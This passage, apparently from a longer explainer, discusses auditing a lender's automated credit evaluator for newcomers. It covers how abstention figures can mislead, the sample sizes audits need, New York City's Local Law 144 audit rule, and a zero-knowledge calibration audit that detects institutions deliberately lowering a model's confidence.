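The last two are easy to calculate in a way that makes the evaluator look better than it is. Suppose the lender's software abstained on 100 newcomers and 990 other applicants last year.

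| After the abstention | Newcomers | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Got a loan | 45 | 693 |
| Received a formal refusal | 30 | 198 |
| Gave up or never replied | 25 | 99 |
| Share without a loan | 55% | 30% |

If the lender counts only formal refusals, 30% of the abstentions on newcomers ended without a loan. But another 25 newcomers gave up, perhaps because the lender asked for a document they couldn't get. Counting them raises the share to 55%. If 85 of the 100 newcomers would have repaid, at least 40 of those 85 didn't get a loan.

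Time to decision can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the lender has decided 40 of 100 newcomers' files in a median of four days, and the other 60 are still open after a month. The four-day median is accurate for the decided files, but the median for all 100 is more than a month.

A gap in refusal rates between groups doesn't prove that reviewers are unfair, because the applicants may differ in ways that matter for repayment. To check, the auditor can mix synthetic files that have the same evidence but different identities into the reviewers' queue. If reviewers refuse the newcomer's version more often, those differences can't be the reason.

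### How many cases are enough

An auditor who draws 1,000 applicants at random, from a population in which 1% are newcomers, will find about ten newcomers. Suppose the evaluator handles all ten correctly. The calculation behind the earlier figure of 59 error-free cases also gives the highest error rate u that is compatible, at 95% confidence, with n cases without an error:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Cases without an error | Highest compatible error rate |
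|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

An evaluator that judges ten newcomers correctly could still be wrong about one newcomer in four. To conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, an auditor needs 59 cases if the evaluator makes no errors and 93 if it makes one. Comparing groups takes more cases. To have a good chance of detecting that an evaluator abstains on 20% of one group and 10% of another, an auditor needs about 200 people from each.

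The auditor should therefore include every newcomer instead of a random sample of applicants. Even then, a lender that approves 45 newcomers a year needs over a year to approve 59, and must then wait to see whether they repay.

Synthetic files are much easier to produce, but they can make results look more precise than they are. Twenty situations with eight identities each make 160 files. If the evaluator misunderstands one situation, it will probably get all eight versions wrong, so the full set may show little more about how well it recognises missing evidence than 20 files would. Even a perfect result would be consistent with an error rate of up to 14%.

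### New York City's audit rule

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a legally required audit can treat small groups. The law bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The law doesn't apply to loans, but the nurse's lender could run into the same problems if it copied its audit method.

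The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection requires auditors to calculate the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic category that the tool selects, and to do the same for combinations of the two. The auditor then divides each category's share by that of the most selected category to get the *impact ratio*. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each category that scores above the median.

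An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still include the number of applicants in the category, their selection or scoring rate, and the auditor's reason for the exclusion. Readers can therefore work out the missing ratio themselves.

There is a statistical case for it. In one of DCWP's examples, 41 of the 2,584 applicants (1.6%) are Native American. The tool selected 18 of them (44%), but with so few people the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 59%, so an impact ratio based on the 44% figure would look more exact than it is.

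But a percentage is the wrong way to decide which groups are too small. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, a category of 1,900 people falls under the 2% limit, even though that is enough people for a reliable ratio. Another of DCWP's examples has only 168 applicants, and the auditor must report a ratio for a category of four people because they make up 2.4% of the total. A better rule would require a ratio for every category, along with the range of values compatible with the data.

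The rule also omits much of what an audit of unfamiliar people needs. It has no category for newcomers, and applicants of unknown sex or race appear only as a total, outside the main calculations. For tools that give scores, the rule doesn't specify how to count people who didn't get one. Suppose a tool gives no score to 40 of the 100 people in a category and scores 30 of the other 60 above the median. The category's rate is 50% if the auditor excludes the 40 unscored people and 30% if the auditor includes them.

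Gerchick and colleagues studied all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Most reported no impact ratio below four-fifths, the level under which US agencies generally suspect discrimination, though the law sets no pass mark. But many applicants' sex or race was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues show that accounting for these applicants could often have put the tools below four-fifths. They also cite an earlier study in which 20% of impact ratios had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups.

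DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the city's page for the rule, lists it as effective from 5 July 2023. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached DCWP. The department agreed to most of the recommended changes.

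Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP has more money and staff and a new research division, and that automated decisions are among its priorities. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More inspections could uncover missing or faulty audits, but they won't extend a correct audit to groups the rule doesn't require it to cover.

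### When an institution abstains on purpose

An institution could also misuse abstention by artificially lowering its model's confidence about people it wants to turn away. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes an audit that can detect this without requiring the institution to reveal its model.

The audit checks the model's *calibration*, or how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. The auditor assembles a reference dataset of people whose outcomes are known, runs the model on them and groups the predictions by confidence. If 95 of 100 predictions made with 60% confidence are correct, the model's confidence in that group is 35 points too low, and the auditor has reason to investigate why.

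Accuracy alone wouldn't reveal this. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, tampering with a credit model's confidence left its accuracy at about 92%. The average gap across all bands isn't very revealing either, because it rose only from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, while the gap in the affected band was over 11. The audit therefore tests each band separately against a limit the auditor announces in advance.

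A lender may not want to hand over its model, and an auditor can't simply trust the lender's own figures. The audit therefore uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

1. The lender commits to its model, which works like putting it in a sealed envelope. The lender can't change it afterwards, and the auditor can't look inside.
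2. For each person in the reference dataset, the lender proves that the sealed model produced the probabilities used in the audit.
3. It proves that it put each prediction in the correct band and added up the confidence and the correct answers properly.
4. The auditor learns only whether every band's gap was within the limit.

The proof for the credit model took 0.42 seconds per person on a laptop, so 2,000 people would take 14 minutes. The proof for a large image model took 333 seconds per item, so 2,000 items would take nearly eight days. A proof for a large language model would probably take far longer.

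If the reference dataset contains nobody from the group that the institution wants to turn away, the audit never measures the model's confidence about them, and a tampered model can pass. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the affected people from their reference datasets, the tampering became harder to detect. The auditor should collect the dataset independently, because an institution that supplies its own can leave those people out.

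An audit can miss the problem even when its dataset includes the group, if many other people fall in the same band. Suppose the 100 people with 95% accuracy share the 60% band with 900 people about whom the model is right 60% of the time. The model is then right about 635 of the 1,000, and the gap shrinks from 35 points to 3.5. Checking each group separately would reveal the problem, but only for groups the auditor thought to define.

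Models can also be badly calibrated by accident, so a failed audit is a reason to investigate, not proof of bad intent. A passed audit doesn't clear the institution either, because it covers only the model's confidence. A lender with a well-calibrated model could still leave newcomers' files at the bottom of the reviewers' queue, which would show up only in the time to decision and the share of abstentions that end without a loan.

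The auditor can't yet use this check for the nurse's case either. A reference dataset needs people with known outcomes, and the lender has never lent to newcomers. Unless another lender or a credit bureau supplies some outcomes, the auditor can't tell whether a model's confidence about newcomers is too low, too high or about right.
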